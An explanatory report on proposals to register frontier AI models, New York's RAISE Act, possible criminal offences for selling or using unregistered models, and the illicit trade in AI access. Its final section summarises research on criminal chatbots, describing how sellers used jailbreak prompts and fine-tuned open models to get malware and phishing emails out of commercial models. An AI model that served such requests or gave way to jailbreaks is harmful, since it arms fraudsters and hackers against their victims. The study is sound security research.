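# Criminal enforcement against black markets in frontier AI models, and the limits of registration

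## What it means to register a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability, like those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some proposals would require developers to register these models with the state and make it illegal to sell or use unregistered ones. The obvious objection is that people who want an unregistered model will find a supplier, so the law would create a black market and burden only those who obey it. The strength of that objection depends partly on which models the rule covers, who has to register them, what information must be shared and what happens to those who don't comply. In late 2026, New York State is about to bring a registration rule into force, though it is much narrower than academic advocates of registration had in mind.

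### Models, weights and access

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question converted into numbers, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes networks of possibly trillions of nodes, each of which specifies one operation, usually an addition or a multiplication. During training, a learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these operations, adjusting them by trial and error on a large body of data until the outputs come closer to the goal. These numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

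Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay with the developer. The developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama family. The developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Hadfield points out that many developers of open-weight models still do not disclose their data sources and training methods.

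Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, they train a new model, often smaller and cheaper, on the original model's outputs. This requires only enough access to the original to collect those outputs.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. They often choose a compute threshold, which imposes a legal duty once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). New York's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would have to run continuously for a little under four months to reach it. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A distilled model may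 fall far below the threshold and still do much of what its larger source can do.

### Registration, disclosure and licensing

Hadfield defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in the life of a jurisdiction. Many registers contain little more than identifying information. A car's owner registers it with a department of motor vehicles, and the car carries a unique identification number. A company doing business in an American state files an address and names an agent to receive legal papers, so that anyone with a claim against it knows where to send them. Firms that make, distribute or import medical devices register themselves and their devices with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

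Licensing goes further than registration because the state examines the applicant or the product against a standard and may refuse. An owner can register a car without knowing how to drive, but has to pass a test to get a driving licence. Similarly, the FDA keeps a register of medical devices, but the riskiest devices also need the agency's approval. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) contrasts its own, lighter proposal with the licences that lawyers, insurers, hospitals and stockbrokers need.

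A legislature can require registration without public disclosure, or the reverse. The two duties differ in who receives the information. A company that publishes a safety report informs its customers, journalists and competitors, whereas a company that registers may inform only officials who have to keep the contents secret. Hadfield compares this to tax, where the authorities see commercial details that nobody expects them to publish.

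In practice, registration resembles licensing more than these definitions suggest. Hadfield observes that where people must register to practise a profession, the state can punish misconduct by taking the registration away. She proposes that an agency that learned of a serious enough risk could likewise suspend an AI model's registration and so halt its lawful use, which she likens to an off switch. A developer under that system needs no permission to start but can continue only while the agency does not object. An opponent of licensing could fairly call this a licence with the decision made later. The burden still differs, because a licensing agency can wait for the developer to persuade it, whereas a registry has to find a reason to act, and the model stays on sale until it does.

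### The 2023 registry proposal

Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published their plan through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was then the Endowment's president, and O'Reilly ran the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018.

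They wanted each government to set up a national registry for generative models above a threshold that combined capability with size, measured by either the computation used in training or the number of parameters (the individual weights). They proposed setting the threshold slightly above GPT-4 because that model had marked such a large jump in capability. The duty to register would therefore have fallen mainly on the next generation of models. In the United States, they suggested a secure office within the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and they thought existing law on export controls and sensitive information might allow the registry to start without a new statute.

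Developers would tell the registry, in confidence, how large each covered model was, how and on what data they had trained it, and what they knew it could do. The weights and the training data would stay with the company. Developers that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register. Hadfield and colleagues would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. This ban would apply to the companies, individuals and government bodies that buy access as well as the developers who sell it.

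Hadfield's 2026 restatement expands the list of what developers would disclose to include the quantity of training data, the tests they have run on the model's behaviour and safety, and what they know of its risks. It still does not require developers to run any test or models to reach any score. Buyers would still have to check that a model is registered, although she now applies this duty to commercial purchasers.

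Her main reason for wanting a register is what the scholar James Scott called legibility. A state can tax or regulate only what its officials can identify, so rulers mapped landholdings and, beginning with the Qin dynasty in China, imposed legal surnames on their subjects. Frontier models are hard to identify in this sense. Older, narrower AI systems came before the agencies that supervise cars or credit decisions, but a general-purpose model has no single use that would bring it before them. Its developer cannot fully explain how it works or predict what a larger version will do. Companies also treat how they build the most advanced models as a trade secret. A regulator with doubts about a car can buy one and crash it, whereas a regulator with API access to a model can test its answers but cannot see which filters the company has applied or be sure that the company has not changed the model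 since the test.

Hadfield says explicitly that the threshold in this proposal marks the point beyond which the state does not know what models exist, and she expects it to move as the technology changes. It does not mark the point at which models become dangerous. Someone who sold an unregistered model would be breaking a reporting rule, and a court could convict them without finding that the model was harmful. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it also makes a heavy punishment harder to justify.

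Hadfield and colleagues accept that most if not all compliance will come from people who mean no harm. They argue that registration is useful partly for this reason, because it separates scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look from the police. This seems only half right, because a list of registered models does not give investigators the name of a developer who stayed off it. They have to find an unregistered model by some other means. Once they have, the list settles the legal position, and a missing registration is usually much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

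Hadfield and colleagues also make arguments for a registry that hold even if every bad actor evades it. They think it is illegitimate in a democracy that only private executives know the scale and capabilities of what their companies are building. A registry would also give the civil service people who understand the technology, and a government could draw on them if it later decided that some models needed licences.

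### New York's RAISE Act

Early in 2026, Hadfield found it striking that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, while China already had one for algorithms and chatbots. The New York State Legislature has since changed this with its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

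Under the Act, as published by the New York State Legislature, only large frontier developers have to register. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has started to. A frontier developer is large if its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition of a "person" excludes governments, and academic research at accredited colleges in the state is exempt.

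The revenue test leaves a gap because a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a model above the compute threshold without having to register with the state. The December 2025 version would have covered such a laboratory because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That version also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final text has no clause on distillation, so a distilled model falls outside the Act unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

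Under the registration duty in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its principal address and New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The section sets no safety standard as a condition of filing, so this is registration and not licensing. It registers developers, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted to register models. The statute doesn't require the statement to describe what a model is or can do, although the state office that receives the statements may ask for more information.

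The state and the public learn about the models in other ways. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, listing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. New York requires developers to publish much of what Hadfield would have them disclose in confidence. But the Act does not itself require a developer to tell anyone the size of a model or the sources of its training data, which are both on her list.

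The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. Its online portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so customers will be able to look up a developer but not a particular model.

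Every penalty in the Act is civil. A developer that fails to file, or that files false information and does not correct it, faces $1,000 for each day, which DIGIT can impose after notice and a hearing. A full year of default would come to $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the lowest revenue that brings a developer within the duty. The Attorney General can sue for much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, where a large frontier developer does any of the following:

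- fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own safety framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- departs from its own safety framework.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports and report incidents too, but these larger fines do not apply to them.

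It is not settled whether the larger fines apply to a company that never registers. A National Law Review guide for developers treats the daily penalty and the Attorney General's fines as distinct provisions. But a developer that files no disclosure statement has arguably failed to "transmit" a document, and section 1428 makes the daily penalty additional to any other under the Act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would proceed against companies that do not register.

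Attorney General Letitia James announced the new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and help investigators elsewhere in her office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, as the unit's incoming head and reported that hiring was under way, about six weeks before the deadline. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the office has also encouraged AI industry employees to come forward as whistleblowers. Insiders may be the best source on what is missing from the register, because companies fill it in themselves.

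The European Union requires providers to report certain models individually. The draft AI Act under discussion in 2023 would have put details of foundation models into a public database, and Hadfield and colleagues objected that some commercial details deserved protection. The Act adopted in 2024 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of New York's, and the Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a large model must also notify the Commission.

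### Whether a buyer or user breaks the law

In New York, as of late November 2026, no law punishes buying or using a frontier model whose developer has not registered. The RAISE Act will not change this when it takes effect, because its duties apply to developers. The National Law Review advises that buying or using another company's AI does not automatically make a business a frontier developer, but that a business that fine-tunes or materially modifies a model should check more closely whether it has become one.

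The daily penalty in section 1428 applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure on file "as required by this section". The Act defines "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model" or "operate", and a company that ran a copy of someone else's model on its own machines could be said to operate it. But the section requires only large frontier developers to file a statement, so the better reading is that a customer who has filed nothing has not missed a required filing. Even on the wider reading, the customer would face a civil penalty and no criminal charge.

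The 2023 proposal would make customers answerable for using an unregistered model, but the New York statute has no such provision. Crowell & Moring warn that companies that deploy or use AI are also exposed to AI enforcement in New York. However, the other laws they discuss cover matters such as chatbot safety and data security, and a company can break those laws while using a model from a fully registered developer. According to The Paypers, California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and the Illinois law that takes effect at the same time as New York's also place their main duties on the laboratories. The EU's notification duty falls on the provider.

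## Who would commit an offence by selling or using an unregistered model

Hadfield and colleagues proposed a ban on unregistered models in 2023 but did not draft the offence it would require. A criminal statute would have to define the forbidden act for each kind of defendant, and what a defendant must have known or intended to be guilty (the mental element). The mental element is unusually important for AI models because a customer often cannot tell from using a model whether it is registered.

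American law grades offences partly by the defendant's state of mind. Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove only that the defendant did the act. Negligence means a reasonable person would have noticed the risk, and recklessness means the defendant noticed it and went ahead. Knowledge means the defendant knew the relevant facts. Wilfulness is usually the hardest to prove because it generally requires that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful. Legislatures tend to punish the lower grades with fines and keep long prison terms for the higher ones.

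### Developers, resellers, hosts, buyers and users

A developer that sells a covered model without registering it is the most straightforward defendant. It knows how much computation it used and whether it has filed, so a prosecutor could prove knowledge from the company's own records. When the offence would begin depends on the statute. New York's duty applies from development onwards, whereas *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) would require developers to register only before public deployment. Hadfield co-wrote that report, which works out the 2023 plan in much more detail.

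A company cannot go to prison, so any prison sentence would fall on a person, such as the executive who decided not to file. Executives who lie to a registry already risk prison. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can receive up to five years. In New York, knowingly filing a false document with a state office is also a crime, with up to four years in prison if the filer intended to defraud the state. An officer who lied in a RAISE Act disclosure statement could therefore face a criminal charge, although the Act's own penalties are civil.

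A reseller buys access to a model, or runs a copy of it, and charges other people to use it, often inside its own app. It would commit an offence by selling access to an unregistered model. If the offence required the reseller to know that the model was unregistered, resellers would have a reason not to ask where their models came from. A legislature could avoid this by making recklessness sufficient for conviction, or by penalising any reseller that failed to check whether a model was registered.

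Hosting companies, which rent out computers or store model files for anyone to download, are a harder case because they may not know what their customers are running, and their contracts may forbid them to look. The fairest offence would probably cover only hosts that keep serving a model after the registry has told them it is unregistered. American copyright law similarly protects online hosts from damages if they promptly remove infringing files after a complaint. But a cloud company that sells access to a model under its own brand is acting as a reseller, and the law could treat it as one.

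A business buyer would commit an offence by using a model without checking whether it was registered, so the state would not have to prove that the buyer knew it was unregistered. A more serious offence could cover a business that learned its model was unregistered and kept using it.

The 2023 proposal covered private users, but advocates of registration have become steadily less interested in them. McKernon and colleagues would still allow small fines on individuals, but write that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model is unlikely to be a good use of public resources. Hadfield has since left private users out.

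### How a buyer would check a model

Combining the 2024 report with Hadfield's later paper gives the following procedure, which this section calls the verification duty:

1. The developer registers its model. The registry gives the model a unique identifier and lists it in a searchable public database, while the technical details stay confidential.
2. The registry issues a digital certificate and a logo for the developer to display. McKernon and colleagues compare these to the certificates behind the padlock icon in a web browser.
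3. Before using the model, the buyer looks up the identifier or checks the certificate. A large customer would probably also have the developer guarantee in the contract that the model is on the register or does not need to be.
4. The buyer goes on checking for as long as it uses the model. Hadfield suggests that software could do this automatically, possibly each time the buyer sends the model a request through an API.
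5. If the registry suspends the registration, the check fails and the buyer has to stop.

The last step is the off-switch, which Hadfield would use if, for example, one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for. But the switch acts on buyers, not the model itself, so anyone who has a copy of the weights and skips the check can keep running it.

Hadfield also expects the duty to help governments regulate foreign developers. A government may have no practical way to punish a company on another continent, but it can penalise that company's customers at home, which makes registration a condition of selling into its market.

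Only models above the threshold must be registered, so a buyer who finds no entry for a model on the public list cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or never had to register. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to reassure their large clients through contractual guarantees, but smaller customers usually can't negotiate such terms. A better rule might require every commercial seller to give buyers either a registration number or a signed statement that the model falls below the threshold.

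McKernon and colleagues compare the verification duty to the checks that banks make on customers, pharmacies on prescriptions and employers on new staff. They cite E-Verify, the government system for confirming that a new employee may work in the United States. Federal law does not require most private employers to use E-Verify, but all of them must examine new employees' identity and work documents. An employer that does so in good faith generally has a defence if the documents turn out to be forged. Employers can be imprisoned for hiring unauthorised workers only if they do so knowingly and as a pattern or practice, and for no more than six months. The comparison therefore supports civil fines for a buyer that skips the check and, at most, a short prison sentence for one that persistently buys models it knows to be unregistered.

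### Fines and prison terms

McKernon and colleagues want to enforce registration mainly by excluding unregistered models from the market, with fines as a secondary measure. They argue that a phone maker or search engine company that could be fined for using an unregistered model would insist on proof of registration from its supplier, so the state would need fewer inspectors. They point to the Internal Revenue Service, whose enforcement depends on how many auditors it can afford.

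McKernon and colleagues recommend fining developers that fail to comply either a daily amount or a percentage of annual turnover. They argue that a fixed sum is hard to set when some models come from small academic teams and others from very rich companies. The European Union's data protection law, one of their examples, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. New York's flat daily fine is far lighter for a large developer. Buyers would pay fines in proportion to how much they used the model, and large organisations in proportion to turnover as well. The duty on buyers would be delayed for six to twelve months while the government explained it to the public.

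Others have proposed harsher punishment. The clearest example is the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Senate that Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced in January 2025. It concerns a model's country of origin, not its registration. The bill would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, as well as exports to China. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties in existing export-control law.

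Under the bill, someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model such as DeepSeek could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. TechInformed reported a maximum fine of $100 million for companies. The bill's criminal clause requires wilfulness, so "knowingly" slightly overstates the risk to users. Someone who knew a model was Chinese but had never heard of the ban would have a good defence.

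The bill's extremely wide definitions cover any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and AI itself includes any software that uses computation to make or aid decisions. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill attacked the very idea of scientific exchange with China. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that it could damage American technical leadership. In one respect, an ordinary person would still find Hawley's rule easier to follow than a registration rule, because most users of DeepSeek know that it comes from China but hardly any could say how many operations went into training it.

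The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) is a less certain example. The bill, from an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a licensing system with permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and emergency powers. The group's list of the bill's key policies does not mention prison, but its communications director said that the bill would "impose civil and criminal liability on developers", according to FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers*. On that description, criminal liability would fall on the companies that build models, whereas Hawley's bill could reach a person who downloads one.

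### Crimes that already cover trade in models

Prosecutors can already charge someone who steals a model or smuggles it abroad, even without a registry. Several federal offences apply, but each covers only part of the trade.

| Offence | Conduct it could cover | Mental element | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Taking secret weights or training methods, or buying them from a thief | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that this will harm the owner; a buyer must know that the material is stolen | 10 years |
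| Economic espionage | The same conduct for the benefit of a foreign government | Intent or knowledge that the conduct will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |
| Computer fraud | Breaking into a developer's systems or a customer's account to obtain information | Intentional access without authorisation | 1 year for a basic first offence; 5 years if done for commercial gain or if the information is worth more than $5,000 |
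| Export-control violation | Sending controlled technology abroad without a required licence | Wilfulness | 20 years |

Trade-secret law is the most useful of these against a black market because it covers buyers as well as thieves. It doesn't apply to open weights, which are no longer secret. Computer-fraud law covers a hacker who copies weights from a developer's servers, but probably not a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a computer system do not break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Distillation through an ordinary paid account may therefore not be covered. Export controls generally don't apply to material that anyone can freely obtain, so they don't cover most open weights.

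None of these offences covers a developer that lawfully trains its own model and sells it at home without registering it, because the developer has not stolen, broken into or exported anything. A registration offence would fill this gap, which is narrower than talk of a black market in AI might suggest.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how hard it can be to prove the mental element even when the act is clear. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models but did not contain model weights. While still at Google, he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after an 11-day trial,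 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

The US Department of Justice argued that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. It cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he planned to help the country reach an international level of computing power. But Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had to show what Ding intended when he took the files, and his application, made later in 2023, was weak evidence of that.

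The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge went above that range because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution for Google's losses. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

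A trial for selling an unregistered model would mostly concern what the seller knew about the model. The prosecutor would not have to prove a plan to help a foreign state.

### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not readily check its customers' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

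CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown. But an online service does not normally know its users' citizenship. A billing address or an internet connection may suggest where someone is, but neither proves nationality. Each mistake about nationality could have violated export controls, so Anthropic had good reason to cut off Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

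A registry would avoid this problem because a model's registration status is the same for every customer and the government publishes it. A seller would not have to investigate each user before answering a request.

The directive is also the closest anyone has come so far to using Hadfield's off-switch, and it shows how disruptive that could be. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern, which the company understood to be a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear, transparent statutory process. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asked more broadly who sets the criteria for restricting access and what recourse people have if they are denied it.

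A registry that could suspend a model would need answers to those questions, especially if continued use were a crime. A hospital might have built its scheduling software on a model that was lawful until the registry suspended it. The hospital would need notice and time to change supplier before anyone could reasonably prosecute it. An emergency might justify cutting off access immediately, but the registry could do that by ordering the developer to stop serving the model, without criminalising customers.

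### Constitutional limits

American courts have ruled on criminal registration laws, mostly ones that require people or guns to be registered. Their decisions leave lawmakers plenty of room to regulate AI companies but much less to punish ordinary users.

*Lambert v. California* (1957) concerned a Los Angeles rule that anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days had to register with the police. Lambert, convicted of forgery, had lived there for over seven years without registering. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction for failing to register because there was no evidence that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty. The Court reasoned that merely being in a city gives people no reason to look up the law, whereas people running a business can expect some regulation. *Lambert* would be of little help to a company that spends hundreds of millions of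 dollars training a model. It might help a private user, although running a model is more active than living in a city, and courts have applied the decision narrowly.

*Haynes v. United States* (1968) limits who can be required to register. Miles Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun. The federal registration duty then fell mainly on people who had already broken the law in making or acquiring such a weapon, so registering it amounted to a confession. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional right against self-incrimination was a complete defence. Congress then changed the law to make manufacturers, importers and sellers register the weapons, and to stop prosecutors from using the registration as evidence of earlier offences. The Court upheld the new law in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

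An AI registry would conflict with *Haynes* if it required anyone holding an unregistered model to register it, because a person with stolen weights could not do so without admitting to the theft. The problem mostly disappears if developers have the duty to register instead, because developing a model is lawful and companies have no right against self-incrimination. Buyers would only have to check the register, which would not require them to admit to a crime.

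The most important case in practice is *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle that had been modified so that it could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that had to be registered. He said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle a machine gun. It reasoned that many people own guns innocently and that Congress probably did not mean to expose them to ten years in prison for an honest mistake. The Court was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could in principle write a different mental element into a new law. Unless it did so clearly, courts would probably read an AI offence in the same way.

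The feature that matters for a frontier model is the amount of computation used to train it, which users cannot see and many developers do not publish. A prosecutor following *Staples* would have to prove that the user knew the model was above the threshold, or at least knew the facts that put it there. *Freed* is more favorable to prosecutors on a separate issue, whether the defendant must know that the item is unregistered. The defendants possessed hand grenades, and the Court did not require proof that they knew the grenades were unregistered, because it thought nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing a grenade was not an innocent act. Using a chatbot is an innocent act for almost everyone who does it, so a court might well require proof that the user knew about the missing registration too.

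Free speech protections could also limit an offence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel had gone further and struck down a licensing rule for encryption code as a restraint on speech before publication, but the court later withdrew that opinion.

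Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because people cannot read them to learn how the model works. A registration rule based on computing power also applies regardless of a model's output, which brings it closer to *Corley*. A researcher who had to register before publishing weights could still argue that the state was requiring permission to speak, particularly if the registry could suspend the registration. A company selling access to a chatbot would find that argument much harder to make.

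### Three difficult cases

Suppose an accounting firm buys access to a model from a supplier that falsely claims to have registered it. If the firm took the salesman's word without checking the public list, it has broken the verification duty and could fairly be fined. It should not face a criminal charge, because it did not knowingly use an unregistered model. If the firm did check, but the supplier had secretly provided an unregistered model under a genuine registration number, the firm has done everything the duty requires, and the law should give it a good-faith defence like the employer's. The supplier would be guilty of the registration offence and probably of fraud. Once the firm learns the truth, it has to stop using the model, because any further use would be knowing.

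The 2023 proposal would have made it unlawful for a student to download an open-weight model and run it on a university server if the model was above the threshold and unregistered. Hadfield's 2026 version would not penalise the student, who is not a commercial purchaser. She leaves open whether even a business should have to check registration when it downloads an open-weight model for internal use. One reason she gives is that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside her definition of a frontier model. That was already doubtful when she wrote. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. A threshold just above GPT-4 could therefore include models that students can download, although New York's threshold of 10^26 would exclude the Llama model.

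Prosecuting the student would be difficult as well as unpopular. The state would probably have to prove that the student knew how much computation had gone into the model, and *Lambert* might provide a further defence if the government had done little to publicise the rule. Acting against whoever published the weights would make more sense. But if the student put the model on a website and charged for access, they would become a reseller and could reasonably be expected to check.

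The choice of mental element matters most for resellers who don't ask what they are selling. Suppose someone buys cheap access to a powerful model from an anonymous supplier and resells it through a website without asking which model it is. This reseller can truthfully deny knowing that the model is unregistered. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only under a strict test. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts also follow, the defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness or a general lack of curiosity is not enough.

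A prosecutor might meet that test with messages in which the supplier offered to name the model and the reseller asked not to be told. Without such messages, a reseller who never asked about the model would have a fair chance of acquittal under a knowledge standard. Recklessness would be easier to prove, since an anonymous supplier and an unusually low price are obvious warnings. A breach of the verification duty would be easier still, because the state would only have to show that the reseller sold access without checking the list. For most resellers, a substantial fine for that breach would be simpler to impose than a prison sentence and would not require proof of what they suspected.

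## The illicit trade in AI models and access to them

A black market in AI already exists, but very little of it deals in the unregistered models that a registration law would ban. The term covers four different goods: chatbots sold to criminals, cheap or stolen access to ordinary commercial models, models distilled against the original developer's terms, and stolen weights. They differ most in how far the seller depends on a lawful company. Sellers of criminal chatbots or cheap access usually pass each request to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which can refuse to answer it. A distiller needs the company's servers only until it has collected enough outputs, and a thief with a copy of the weights doesn't need them at all.

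| Goods | Usual suppliers | Usual buyers | Price | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbots | Small sellers who add a website and a prompt to someone else's model | Would-be fraudsters and hackers | Mostly $10 to $200 a month | Breach of the model provider's terms; a crime if the seller means to help customers commit one |
| Resold or stolen access | Account resellers, middlemen and thieves | Bargain hunters, and people in countries where the provider does not sell | Often 70 to 90 per cent below the official price | Sharing a genuine account usually only breaks a contract; using stolen keys or payment cards is a crime |
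| Distilled models | AI companies that compete with the original developer | Ordinary businesses and the public | Often free to download | Breach of terms; possibly fraud if the distiller opened accounts under false names |
| Stolen weights | Hackers and insiders | Rival developers and foreign states have most to gain | None established; leaked copies have circulated free | Theft of trade secrets, and often computer fraud |

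### Criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers on hacking forums began to advertise chatbots that would write malicious software and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM (large language model) applications", was the first systematic study of them. The researchers, at Indiana University Bloomington, examined 212 such services. Only 14 were sold in underground markets. The other 198 were apps that anyone could open on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary websites where users build chatbots on top of existing models and share them.

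The researchers found the 14 by collecting 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 keywords, used GPT-4 to filter the results and checked what remained by hand, which left 25 relevant listings from 11 sellers. The earliest dated from April 2023, and most of the growth came in July and August.

On Poe and FlowGPT, the researchers searched with 73 keywords and used a classifier to pick out apps with suspicious descriptions. They then sent each app the kind of request that underground sellers featured in their advertisements, such as a demand for ransomware. They counted an app as malicious if it gave a usable answer at least once in three tries. This test could overcount, because safety training in 2023 was patchy and an app not built for crime might have met the standard. The 14 products are therefore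 better evidence of a trade than the full 212.

The sellers built very little themselves. Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models, six of which belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic and were available only over the internet. The other two were versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models that other people had fine-tuned to answer almost anything. Where a model had safety training, sellers used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around it. The researchers recovered 182 of these prompts.

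Prices ranged from a single payment of about $5 to a subscription of $199 a month. A conventional computer worm on the same kind of forum cost $399. The researchers could measure earnings for only one service, WormGPT, which charged €109 a month. Its two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other customers complained of the same thing, so some of that revenue may have come from defrauding customers.

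Buyers who did receive something often got poor value. The researchers obtained working samples of nine services and asked them for programs to exploit two known security flaws. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of those from earlier campaigns that had not used AI. Much more capable models are now on sale, so these results are weak evidence of what a criminal could buy today.

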